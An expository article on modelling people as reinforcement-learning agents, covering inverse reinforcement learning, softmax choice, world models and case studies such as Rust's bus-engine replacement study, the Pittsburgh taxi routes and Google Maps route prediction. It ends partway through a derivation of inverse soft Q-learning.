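# Modelling people as reinforcement-learning agents: the assumptions, and the difficulty of learning world models

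## What it means to model a person as a reinforcement-learning agent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer, who may be a researcher or a machine, watches a person make a series of choices, assumes that the person is seeking some kind of reward, and works out which reward would explain the choices. IRL is called inverse because it reverses the problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a programmer supplies a reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can.

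The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had been working on a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and find that the mathematics is nearly the same but the purposes differ. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under a policy that nobody has tried. For instance, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed what would happen if Denmark cut it. Machine-learning researchers mostly want a reward they can give to a machine. Barnes and colleagues, for example, fitted route preferences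 to 110 million trips in Google Maps and used them to recommend routes.

Imitation learning is a simpler approach that copies a person's behaviour without inferring what they want, so it doesn't need to assume that the person is choosing well. But copied behaviour is a poor guide to what the person will do once the roads or the taxes change. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) hope that what people want stays much the same when their circumstances change, so that an observer who knows the reward can work out the new behaviour.

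### The parts of a decision process

The usual model of choice over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the person is in some state $s$, a description of the situation, and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. These probabilities are called the environment dynamics. A reward function $r(s,a)$ represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. A discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is five steps away counts for about 5.9 now.

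A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$. It describes behaviour and nothing else. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from there on, and the best achievable value obeys a rule known as the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') \Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. The quantity in the square brackets, usually written $Q(s,a)$, is the value of one particular action. Although $V$ appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution when $\beta$ is below 1, and a computer can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side.

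A driver with a nearly empty tank can stop for fuel, which takes 5 minutes, or drive past the station. Driving past takes no extra time today, but there is a 1/4 probability that the car runs out of fuel by tomorrow, which loses the driver 40 minutes. Otherwise the driver faces the same choice again. Each lost minute is a reward of −1, the discount factor $\beta$ is 0.9, and the problem ends with a full tank or a breakdown. Stopping is worth −5. Driving past and planning to stop tomorrow is worth $0.9 \times (\tfrac{3}{4} \times -5 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times -40)$, or about −12.4. The driver should therefore stop, and a value of −5 for a nearly empty tank satisfies the Bellman equation. A driver with the same rewards but $\beta = 0$, who gives tomorrow no weight, compares −5 with 0 and drives on.

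### Whose world model?

The Bellman equation contains the true probabilities, $p$. The person deciding what to do and the observer each have only an estimate of $p$, called a world model.

The term "world model" has come to mean several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists uses that range from predictors of a system's dynamics to video generators and learned simulators. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it strictly, as an approximation $\hat p(s'|s,a)$ of the environment dynamics whose error stays within a stated bound. A definition for modelling people has to drop the bound, because a person can act quite sensibly on a badly wrong picture of the world. A person's world model is then any estimate, good or bad, of which states follow which actions.

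That leaves three things to distinguish. The environment dynamics determine what happens. The person's world model and reward together determine what the person chooses. The observer works from their own world model, and observers routinely use it in place of the person's.

Many errors in this subject come from assuming that the person being observed shares the observer's world model, and either person's model may be the wrong one. Suppose a woman walks twenty minutes to a bakery, not knowing that it closed for good yesterday. An observer who knows about the closure, and assumes that she does too, has to conclude that she enjoys the walk or wants to visit a closed bakery. Now suppose a newcomer watches a local driver avoid a road that the driver knows to flood. This time the newcomer's world model is faulty, but the newcomer makes the same kind of mistake by concluding that the driver dislikes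 the road, when she avoids it because of what she knows about it.

An observer can assume, without noticing, that a person's world model equals the environment dynamics. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong one. It is built into the standard likelihood they write down for a record of choices, which is the probability of the whole record given a candidate reward. This likelihood uses the same transition function twice, once to generate the states that followed each choice and once in the person's own calculation of value.

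### Softmax choice and the IRL problem

An agent who obeys the Bellman equation takes the best action every time, barring exact ties. People do not behave like that. The same person facing the same choice will go one way on Monday and another on Tuesday, and under a model of perfect choice a single slip has probability zero, which rules out the correct reward along with the wrong ones. Most observers therefore assume softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice:

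$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

The person is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. The noise scale $\sigma$ has the same units as the reward. When one of two actions is better by $\sigma$, the person picks it with odds of about 2.7 to 1; when it is better by $2\sigma$, the odds are about 7.4 to 1. As $\sigma$ falls towards zero, the probability of picking the better action approaches 1, and as $\sigma$ grows, the two actions become almost equally likely.

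Economists and computer scientists explain the randomness in this formula differently. In dynamic discrete choice, a person's choice looks random only because the observer cannot see all of the person's reasons. In IRL, the choice itself is random, either because the person makes errors or because they have a built-in preference for mixing their actions.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer has a record of states and actions, a world model, a discount factor and a planner, which turns a person's reward function and world model into a policy. One possible planner applies softmax choice to values from the Bellman equation. The observer searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. In practice, this search uses two nested loops. The outer loop proposes a reward function, and the inner loop solves for the values and policy it implies, then scores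 that policy against the record. Ng and Russell's original version made the stricter assumption that the observed behaviour was optimal.

### Learning with and without a world model

Nothing so far says how a person comes to have values for actions. Reinforcement learning offers two routes. A model-based learner estimates which states follow which actions and then plans with the estimate. A model-free learner skips the estimate and adjusts the values directly from experience, as in the rule called Q-learning:

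$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\, r + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The term in brackets measures the learner's surprise. It is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, minus the value the learner expected. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much each surprise changes the stored value.

Suppose a model-free commuter has come to value the highway at −25 minutes and then spends 50 minutes in a jam. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.2$, and treating arrival as the end of the episode, the value drops to −30. After a few more bad mornings, the commuter switches to another road without ever having formed a belief about how often jams occur. A model-based commuter who hears on the radio that roadworks begin tomorrow can switch tomorrow, whereas the model-free commuter has to sit through the jams first.

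The term "model-free" can also describe the observer's method. In model-free IRL, the observer uses the recorded transitions directly and never estimates $p$. The observer can use this method even when the person plans with an elaborate world model. It is convenient when the states are complicated, but Rawat and Rust point out that it still assumes rational expectations, because the recorded transitions take the place of the person's expectations.

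### Three inference problems in one triangle

Richens and colleagues place the goal, the world model and the policy at the corners of a triangle. Given any two, one can try to recover the third. Planning uses the Bellman equation to derive a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used to infer the goal from a policy and a world model.

The remaining problem is to infer the world model from a policy and a goal. It has no settled name, and it is practical whenever the goal is obvious. In professional tennis, a server wants to win the game, so an observer can set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and ask what the server must believe for the choice of serve direction to make sense. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this, with some further restrictions on the form of the beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) also infers a person's beliefs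 about dynamics from behaviour.

A world model inferred from an agent's behaviour may describe the real environment or the agent's beliefs about it. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must have the environment's dynamics encoded in its policy, to within an error that shrinks as the agent improves. The proof works because an agent this competent must have largely accurate expectations. To recover the agent's subjective world model instead, they replace the assumption that it succeeds in the real environment with the assumption that it acts nearly optimally given its beliefs. The difference is large for people, who are often consistent but wrong.

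The triangle also leaves out the planner. Every side of it needs one, because without a planner nothing links what a person wants, what they expect and what they do.

### A worked example

A commuter chooses each morning between a highway and a side street. The highway takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, while the side street always takes 30. An observer sees the commuter take the highway on 73% of mornings and assumes the commuter chooses by softmax with a noise scale of 5 minutes.

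Let $p$ be the probability the commuter assigns to a jam, and let $b$ be his liking for the highway, measured in the extra minutes he would drive to use it. One morning's choice has no effect on the next, so discounting does not affect it. The side street has value −30. The commuter expects the highway to take $20 + 30p$ minutes on average, so its value is $-(20 + 30p) + b$. The highway's value minus the side street's is $10 - 30p + b$.

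Softmax choice turns the 73% into a difference in value. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and that is what a gap of one noise scale produces. So the gap is 5 minutes:

$$10 - 30p + b = 5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad b = 30p - 5$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. A commuter who expects a jam every other morning ($p = 0.5$) must have a preference for the highway itself worth 10 minutes, while one who expects a jam one morning in six must have no such preference. Both behave identically, so watching for another thousand mornings would only make the estimate of the 73% more precise, without showing which commuter we are watching.

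Different assumptions about how the person plans give further answers. Some people plan for the best case and others for the worst, and the noise scale was also a guess. Every row below predicts that the person takes the highway on 73% of mornings.

| How the commuter plans | Noise scale | Believed chance of a jam | Liking for the highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| By average time | 5 min | 1/2 | 10 min |
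| By average time | 5 min | 1/6 | 0 |
| By average time | 10 min | 1/6 | 5 min |
| By best case (20 min) | 5 min | any | −5 min |
| By worst case (50 min) | 5 min | any | 25 min |

The second row illustrates all three sides of the triangle. Someone who knows that $p = 1/6$ and $b = 0$ can calculate the 73% by planning. Someone who knows the 73% and $p = 1/6$ can use IRL to infer $b = 0$. Someone who knows the 73% and is sure that the commuter cares only about time can infer $p = 1/6$. An observer with traffic records showing a jam on one morning in six could also assume rational expectations and reach the same row, rightly or wrongly.

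Whether it matters which row is true depends on what we want to predict. If the side street gets 5 minutes slower, the first two rows both predict that highway use rises to 88%. If the city ends the jams for good and the commuter knows it, the row with $b = 10$ predicts 98% highway use, which leaves 2 cars in 100 on the side street, while the row with $b = 0$ predicts 88%, which leaves 12.

### What the frame assumes

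Treating a person as a reinforcement-learning agent takes six assumptions, and researchers disagree about each of them.

1. There is a boundary between the person and the environment. By convention, whatever the chooser cannot change at will lies outside, so a tired leg or an empty stomach is part of the situation that the person faces. The process that computes the reward lies outside as well.

2. The state holds everything that matters for what happens next. Given the present state and the action, earlier history adds nothing. When a person sees only part of the state, Zhu defines the policy over the whole history of observations and actions instead. The observer also has to know what the person was responding to. A commuter who checks a perfectly reliable traffic report, and takes the side street on exactly the 27% of mornings when it announces a jam, also produces the 73%, with no noise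 whatever.

3. A single number measures how much the person wants each outcome. Time, comfort, money and pride all convert to one scale, and the person's aim is the discounted sum. In the example, this is what allows a liking for the highway to come out in minutes.

4. The person has a world model, in the sense of expectations about where actions lead. It may equal the environment dynamics or differ from them. For a model-free learner, stored values take its place.

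5. Some planner connects the reward and the world model to the policy, and the observer knows its form. It may be perfect maximisation, softmax choice, or something more limited. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), the person's foresight varies with the state.

6. The reward, the world model and the planner hold still while the observer collects data, or else change by a rule that the observer can write down. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on uncertain and suboptimal people took the policy as fixed over time, and studies a person who is still learning. A commuter who took the highway on half of mornings in the spring and on 96% of them in the autumn has averaged 73% too.

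## The view that people plan nearly optimally in a world they know

The standard model in economics and in IRL treats people as good planners who know how their world works. A person has a stable reward function and a world model that equals the environment dynamics, and takes the action with the highest value, apart from some randomness described by softmax choice. Users of the model claim that a maintenance manager, for example, chooses as if he had solved the Bellman equation, without solving it in his head, because long practice has led him to roughly the same choices.

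The model is attractive partly because a reward function is usually a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy, as Ng and Russell argued in 2000. When driving, for example, the best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a complete table of policies needs a separate policy for each destination. With $S$ road segments and $A$ possible turns at each, that is about $S^2A$ numbers. A table of rewards needs only $SA$, because a preference such as a dislike of unpaved roads doesn't change with the destination. If the reward depends on a few features of each road, one number per feature is enough.

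Rewards may also carry over to changed conditions, where copied behaviour fails. The best evidence that this works with people comes from field experiments. Rawat and Rust point to Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who in 2006 estimated a model from an experiment's control group and used it to accurately predict how the treated group would change its behaviour. Peter Lee and colleagues also succeeded with this method in 2026, using a model of people who consume stories in instalments. These are hard tests because the control group had never faced the conditions under which the model had to predict behaviour.

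### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The best-known example in dynamic discrete choice is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). Its subject is Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or install a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine cost thousands of dollars at once, while waiting meant higher running costs and a greater risk of a breakdown. Rust used ten years of Zurcher's records to infer how he weighed these costs.

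The state in Rust's model is $x$, the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping the engine has a reward of $-c(x)$, where $c$ is a running cost that rises with mileage. Replacing it has a reward of $-RC - c(0)$, where $RC$ is the cost of the replacement. In the simplest version, the best policy is to keep every engine below a threshold mileage and replace every engine above it. Zurcher did not follow this policy, since he replaced one engine at 82,400 miles and another at 387,300.

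The usual statistical fix is to add random errors to the model's predictions. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the errors imply that someone the theory assumes to be an optimal planner randomly departs from the plan. He assumed instead that Zurcher knew things that weren't in the records. For example, a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly would be a reason to keep its engine for another month, and empty service bays in the workshop would be a reason to replace it now.

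### Softmax choice from taste shocks

Let $\varepsilon(a)$ be the part of the reward for action $a$ that the person sees and the observer does not. Economists call these terms taste shocks. The person takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, so the choice is not random from their point of view. The observer sees only $s$, and so can work out only the probability that the person will take each action.

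That probability depends on how the shocks vary. Rust built on Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices and assumed that each shock is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Up to a constant that has no effect on choices, the probability that a shock falls below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z/\sigma})$. Action $a$ wins if every rival's shock is smaller than $Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') + \varepsilon(a)$. To get the probability of a win, multiply the chances of these events for a given $\varepsilon(a)$, then average over $\varepsilon(a)$. Substituting $u = e^{-\varepsilon(a)/\sigma}$ turns the average into an easy integral:

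$$\pi(a|s) = \int_0^\infty \exp\Big\{-u \sum_{a'} e^{[Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)]/\sigma}\Big\}\,du = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

This is the softmax formula. Researchers choose the Gumbel distribution in large part because other distributions, such as the normal, don't give a formula this simple.

The person also knows that new shocks will arrive next month and expects to make use of them. So the maximum in the Bellman equation gives way to the expected value of the best option:

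$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$$

Researchers call this the soft Bellman equation. For the commuter who knows that the highway jams on one morning in six, the highway is worth −25 minutes and the side street −30, with a noise scale of 5. The soft value of his morning is about −23.4, which is higher than −25 because on some mornings he will see a reason to prefer the side street and take it.

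The equation holds only if, once the mileage is known, this month's shocks don't help the person predict next month's. Rust called this a strong assumption and tested it. The assumption passed for the 37 buses bought in 1975 but clearly failed for the newer ones, perhaps because some buses were persistently better than others.

### Nested fixed-point estimation, step by step

Rust worked with 104 buses and 8,156 monthly observations. His method puts one search inside another:

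1. Estimate the mileage transitions. Rust divided mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles and used the odometer readings to estimate how often a bus moved up by zero, one or two bins in a month. For the newer buses the answers were 30%, 69% and 1%. A new engine resets the count to zero.
2. Propose a replacement cost $RC$ and a rate at which running costs rise with mileage.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for those costs. This is the inner loop, and its solution gives a probability of replacement in each mileage bin.
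4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the decisions that Zurcher actually made.
5. Adjust the proposed costs to raise that product, and return to step 3. This is the outer loop.
6. Re-estimate the costs and the mileage transitions together. Rust found that this last step changed almost nothing.

On an IBM personal computer of the time, step 3 took about a minute.

Raising the replacement cost postpones replacement, and so does lowering the discount factor $\beta$, so Rust could not estimate both from the records. He therefore fixed $\beta$ at 0.9999 a month, equivalent to an interest rate of about 0.1% a year, and compared the result with $\beta = 0$, a manager who looks only at this month's costs. The forward-looking version fitted better, with p-values of 0.03 for the newer buses and 0.05 for the 1975 ones. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) reprocessed the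 raw records, corrected errors in the original analysis and repeated Rust's estimates and tests. The p-value for the 1975 buses rose from 0.053 to 0.078, so the result for those buses is weaker than Rust reported.

This is modest evidence that Zurcher looked ahead, and it weakens as Rust allows more flexible cost curves. When the curve can take any shape, the model of a short-sighted manager fits just as well as the forward-looking one, but the running costs it implies are implausible. With $\beta = 0$, the estimates for the newer buses imply that monthly running costs rise by about 126 dollars for every 5,000 miles, so an engine with 300,000 miles on it costs some 7,500 dollars a month more to run than a fresh one. With $\beta = 0.9999$, Rust put the rise at 3.75 dollars per 5,000 miles, or 225 dollars a month at 300,000 miles. Zurcher told Rust that maintenance costs rose very slowly with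 mileage, which fits the second estimate and contradicts the first.

The model could also explain why Zurcher replaced the engines in newer buses 57,600 miles sooner on average than those in older buses, even though they cost about 25% more to replace. According to the estimates, he thought the newer buses' running costs rose more than twice as fast. This explanation is sensible, but Rust inferred the steeper costs from the early replacements themselves and had no maintenance bills to check them against.

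Zurcher himself provided a better check. Rust showed him several curves of how the chance of replacement might depend on mileage and asked which described what he did. Zurcher picked the curves from the two cost functions that Rust preferred, in which the monthly chance levels off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles.

Rust then asked how many engines Zurcher would buy at other prices. The forward-looking and short-sighted versions of the model agree at 4,343 dollars, the price Madison actually paid for parts. They disagree at every other price, and the short-sighted manager reacts much more strongly to price. Prices had hardly moved in the past, so a curve fitted to past purchases could not have separated the two versions. Economists want a reward function so that they can predict choices in situations like this, where past data offer little guidance. But without a price change, Rust could not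 test his answer.

### Softmax choice from maximum entropy

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula while working on a different problem, how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell chose the one under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This method fails with real people, because someone who sometimes takes a worse road is not following the best policy under any sensible reward.

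In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng found that a machine could perform as well as a person without knowing the true reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns. The total reward for a path $\zeta$ is then $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$, where $f_\zeta$ lists the path's feature counts and $\theta$ lists the weights. If the machine's average feature counts match the person's, it earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. But many policies produce the same counts, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them.

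Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a rule. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the person's average counts $\tilde f$, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out one. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the counts do not support. To find it, maximise

$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) - 1\Big)$$

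The first term is the entropy. The second enforces the match in feature counts, and the third makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives $\log P(\zeta) = \theta\cdot f_\zeta + \lambda - 1$, and therefore

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}}$$

This is softmax choice over whole paths, and the multipliers $\theta$ that enforced the match are the reward weights. The probability of a single action is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that begin with it. This gives softmax choice over soft values, with $\sigma$ set to 1 because the weights already determine the scale.

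The derivation works for a road map, where a right turn always leads to the same street. It fails in a random environment because the entropy of a whole path includes the environment's randomness as well as the person's, so maximising it biases the model towards actions with uncertain outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by counting only the uncertainty in each action given what the person has seen so far, which again leads to the soft Bellman equation. They also proved that, for an observer who knows only the environment dynamics and the average feature counts, this distribution gives the best guarantee against badly wrong predictions.

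The 2010 paper tested the method on a simulated helicopter. The researchers made five flawed demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to a good controller's actions, then inferred a reward from them. Judged by the original reward, a controller built on the inferred reward hovered at least as well as the demonstrations. A controller built with a maximum-margin method did poorly because no reward made the noisy flights optimal. The standard model can therefore work with imperfect demonstrators, at least when their mistakes resemble random noise.

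### Maximum-entropy IRL and the Pittsburgh taxis

Maximum-entropy IRL starts from a guess at the weights and repeats the same steps until the feature counts match. For a set of car trips, they go as follows:

1. The backward pass starts at the destination and works back through the network. For each road segment it adds up $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the paths from there to the destination. A turn's share of the total is the probability that the driver takes it.
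2. The forward pass starts at the origin and follows these probabilities outwards, to find how often the driver should use each segment. Multiplying by each segment's features gives the expected feature counts.
3. The gradient is the observed counts minus the expected counts. Each weight moves a little way in the direction of its gap.

The gap in feature counts is also the gradient of the log-likelihood. The log-probability of a path is $\theta\cdot f_\zeta - \log Z$, where $Z$ is the sum in the denominator, and the derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\theta$ is the expected feature count. The weights $\theta$ that match the counts are therefore the ones that make the recorded paths most probable.

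Suppose two routes are identical except that one has four left turns and the other has none, and drivers choose the route without turns on 80% of trips. They then average 0.8 left turns per trip. The weight on left turns starts at zero, so the model splits trips evenly between the routes and predicts an average of 2. The gap, observed minus predicted, is −1.2, so the weight falls. It settles at about −0.35, where the odds against the route with the turns are $e^{4 \times 0.35}$, about 4 to 1.

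Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they tracked by GPS for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each path by 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the weights to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The model predicted the route of each test trip from its origin and destination.

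| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched on at least 90% of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over each action's best path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust say the model correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but the 78.8% is the average share of a trip's distance that the predicted route shared with the real one. By the stricter measure, the model got about half of the trips right. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route achieves most of this accuracy, and the inferred preferences add about 6 percentage points on the first measure and 10 on the second. The test does show that a reward carries over to new trips, since the model used the same 22 weights for every destination in the city.

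The third method in the table also uses softmax choice, but it values each turn by the single best path that follows it. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first street. The two turns at the first junction are then equally good by this measure, so each gets a probability of 50%, and the two routes that share a street get 25% each. The maximum-entropy method gives each route a probability of one third.

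### Why the formulas agree and the people differ

The two derivations agree because of a property of Gumbel shocks. When a person chooses action $a$, the average shock in its favour is $-\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$. This average is larger for rarely chosen actions, because people take them only when they have an unusually strong reason. The commuter takes the side street on 27% of mornings, and on those mornings the shock in its favour averages 6.6 minutes. On mornings when he takes the highway, the shock in the highway's favour averages 1.6 minutes. Averaged over all mornings, the shock in favour of his chosen route is 2.9 minutes, which is exactly $\sigma$ times the entropy of his policy. An agent with hidden reasons therefore has the same values and the same policy as an agent who gets a bonus for being unpredictable.

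The two accounts describe very different commuters, however. In Rust's account, the commuter chooses the best route every morning, so the side street really is better on the days he takes it. In the entropy account, read literally, he likes variety for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone does. Others treat the randomness as error. Ziebart and colleagues' derivation does not need an account of the commuter, because it only describes what an observer may conclude from average feature counts.

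The recorded choices are the same under both accounts, but which account is right matters when someone wants to help the commuter. Suppose a navigation system makes him take the highway every day. If he had good hidden reasons for his detours, he loses 1.6 minutes a morning, the difference between −23.4 and −25. If the detours were mistakes, his commute used to take 26.3 minutes on average, and he gains 1.3 minutes a morning.

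### Google Maps

The largest test of the standard model so far comes from route recommendation. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward function to 110 million trips on a worldwide network with 200 million states. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, and the average drive crossed about 100 road segments. The researchers compared the routes predicted by the fitted reward function with routes based on Google's predicted travel times plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route.

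The relative improvement was 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers such as scooters. For cars worldwide, the share of routes predicted exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The two-wheeler figure comes from a smaller set of cities, since worldwide data did not exist. Raising exact matches by 7 percentage points across the world's roads is an achievement, but about half of all drives still differed from the predicted route.

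The evidence here gives less support to the idea that rewards are compact. The full model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate adjustments for individual stretches of road. In nine test cities, a simple weighted sum of road features raised exact matches for cars from 42.7% to 45.5%. Adding a neural network and the adjustments for individual roads raised them to 50.3%. So most of the gain came from corrections that don't apply in another city, and accuracy also fell when the researchers applied a reward learned in one region to another.

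Some of those corrections have little to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never shut. Drivers knew the road was open and used it, so the fitted model gave it a large bonus. The method thus recorded a mistake in the observer's world model as a preference of the drivers.

Barnes and colleagues also found that a mixed planner did slightly better than the standard ones. It uses soft values, which take every path into account, for the first $H$ road segments and then assumes that the driver follows the single best path to the destination. With $H = 1$ it is the third method in the taxi table, and with no limit on $H$ it is maximum-entropy IRL. The best setting was $H = 10$, and training with it was also 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people weigh all the nearby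 options and use an approximation for the rest of the route.

This is thin evidence for short horizons. The mixed planner predicted 50.3% of car routes exactly, against 50.1% for maximum-entropy IRL, and the p-value for its lead over the next-best method was 0.051. The driver in this model also still follows the best possible route from beyond the tenth segment to the end, so he is not short-sighted in the ordinary sense. Models in which planning depth varies with the state depart further from the standard view.

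### Rational expectations

All of these studies depended on what people expected to happen, but nobody asked them. Assuming rational expectations lets the observer estimate the dynamics from recorded transitions and use the result as the person's beliefs. In his first step, Rust used odometer readings to estimate how fast Zurcher's buses gathered miles, and he took that estimate as Zurcher's expectations.

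The assumption does a great deal of work. With 90 mileage bins and two actions, Zurcher's policy consists of 90 probabilities of replacement. An unrestricted world model for the same problem has about 16,000 transition probabilities, so his choices alone could never reveal what he expected. (Pinning down the reward takes further assumptions even when the world model is known, such as fixing in advance the reward for one action in each state.)

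The assumption is easy to accept for Zurcher's mileage forecasts. He had more than 20 years' experience, an odometer on every bus, and a professional reason to get things right. Rust contrasted him with laboratory subjects, who have little at stake and no time to learn. But Zurcher also had beliefs about breakdowns, which the model includes in the running cost $c(x)$. This cost combines ordinary maintenance with the chance of an unexpected failure and the damage it would do, and Rust could not separate them. If Zurcher had overestimated how often old engines fail, Rust would have estimated a higher cost. So even in this exemplary study, the assumption covers only Zurcher's beliefs about mileage.

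Drivers similarly know which streets connect, and the environment dynamics in both driving studies contain nothing else. Travel time is a feature of the reward, and the observer supplies the figure. A cab driver who wrongly believes that a tunnel is slow will therefore look like someone who dislikes tunnels. People using navigation can see Google's estimates, so their expectations are probably close to the observer's. Some of them presumably also followed the app's advice, in which case their choices partly reflect how the old system ranked routes.

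The assumption is much less safe for decisions that people make once or twice in a lifetime, such as when to retire, and for decisions whose results take years to appear. It is weakest just after conditions change, which is when economists most want to use the model. For example, a commuter who knows exactly how often the highway used to jam may need months to notice that the jams have stopped.

People who know a world may still not plan well in it. Rawat and Rust note that the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so people cannot be perfect planners. Chess players know the rules completely, but there are too many positions for them to consider. Zurcher's problem was much simpler, with two options and one odometer reading per bus, and he faced the same decision every month for decades.

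## The view that people plan well on mistaken beliefs about the world

A driver approaches a red light on an icy road, brakes where she would on dry tarmac, and slides into the junction. She may have planned well using a mistaken world model, in which braking there would have stopped the car in time. An observer who assumes she knows how ice behaves has to conclude instead that she meant to run the light or that she plans badly.

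On this view, as in the standard model, a person has a stable reward function and plans well, apart from some softmax noise, but the observer no longer assumes that the person has rational expectations. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine argue for this view in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* on the grounds that the world is too complicated for anyone to model fully, so people rely on simplified theories that go wrong in regular ways. In a classic experiment they cite, people's judgements about moving objects were closer to an Aristotelian theory of motion than to Newton's, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

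Softmax noise cannot explain regular errors like these. Noise would make a driver brake too early about as often as too late, but a driver who overestimates her tyres' grip brakes too late every time. An assistance system that treated her slide through a red light as evidence of what she wanted would help her run the light.

### Why recorded transitions don't reveal beliefs

The record shows that the driver on the icy road braked and slid. An observer who fits a model to a thousand such entries learns how ice behaves. The observer can't learn the driver's world model in the same way, because the driver expected braking to stop the car, and no entry contains that outcome.

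Her expectations show only in the action she chose, so the observer has to infer which expectations would make it sensible for someone who wants to stop to brake at that point. Her world model also has to stay the same while she is being observed. Reddy and colleagues think this is reasonable for people who still find a system, such as a remote-controlled robot arm, unintuitive after practising with it.

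### Inverse soft Q-learning

Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, starts from a record of someone attempting $n$ tasks with known reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The tasks might be trips to different destinations. Each task $i$ has its own values $Q_i$, but the person brings the same world model, $\hat p_\phi$, to all of them. The observer looks for the values and the world-model parameters $\phi$ that solve

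$$\min_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n,\,\phi}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a|s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_i(s,a)=0 \;\text{ for all } i, s, a$$

Here $D_i$ is the record of states and actions for task $i$, and $\pi_i$ is softmax choice over $Q_i$ with the noise scale set to 1. The quantity $\delta_i$ is the soft Bellman error, the amount by which $Q_i$ violates the soft Bellman equation, and $V_i$ is the soft value that follows from $Q_i$:

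$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} \hat p_\phi(s'|s,a)\Big[r_i(s,a,s') + \beta V_i(s')\Big]$$

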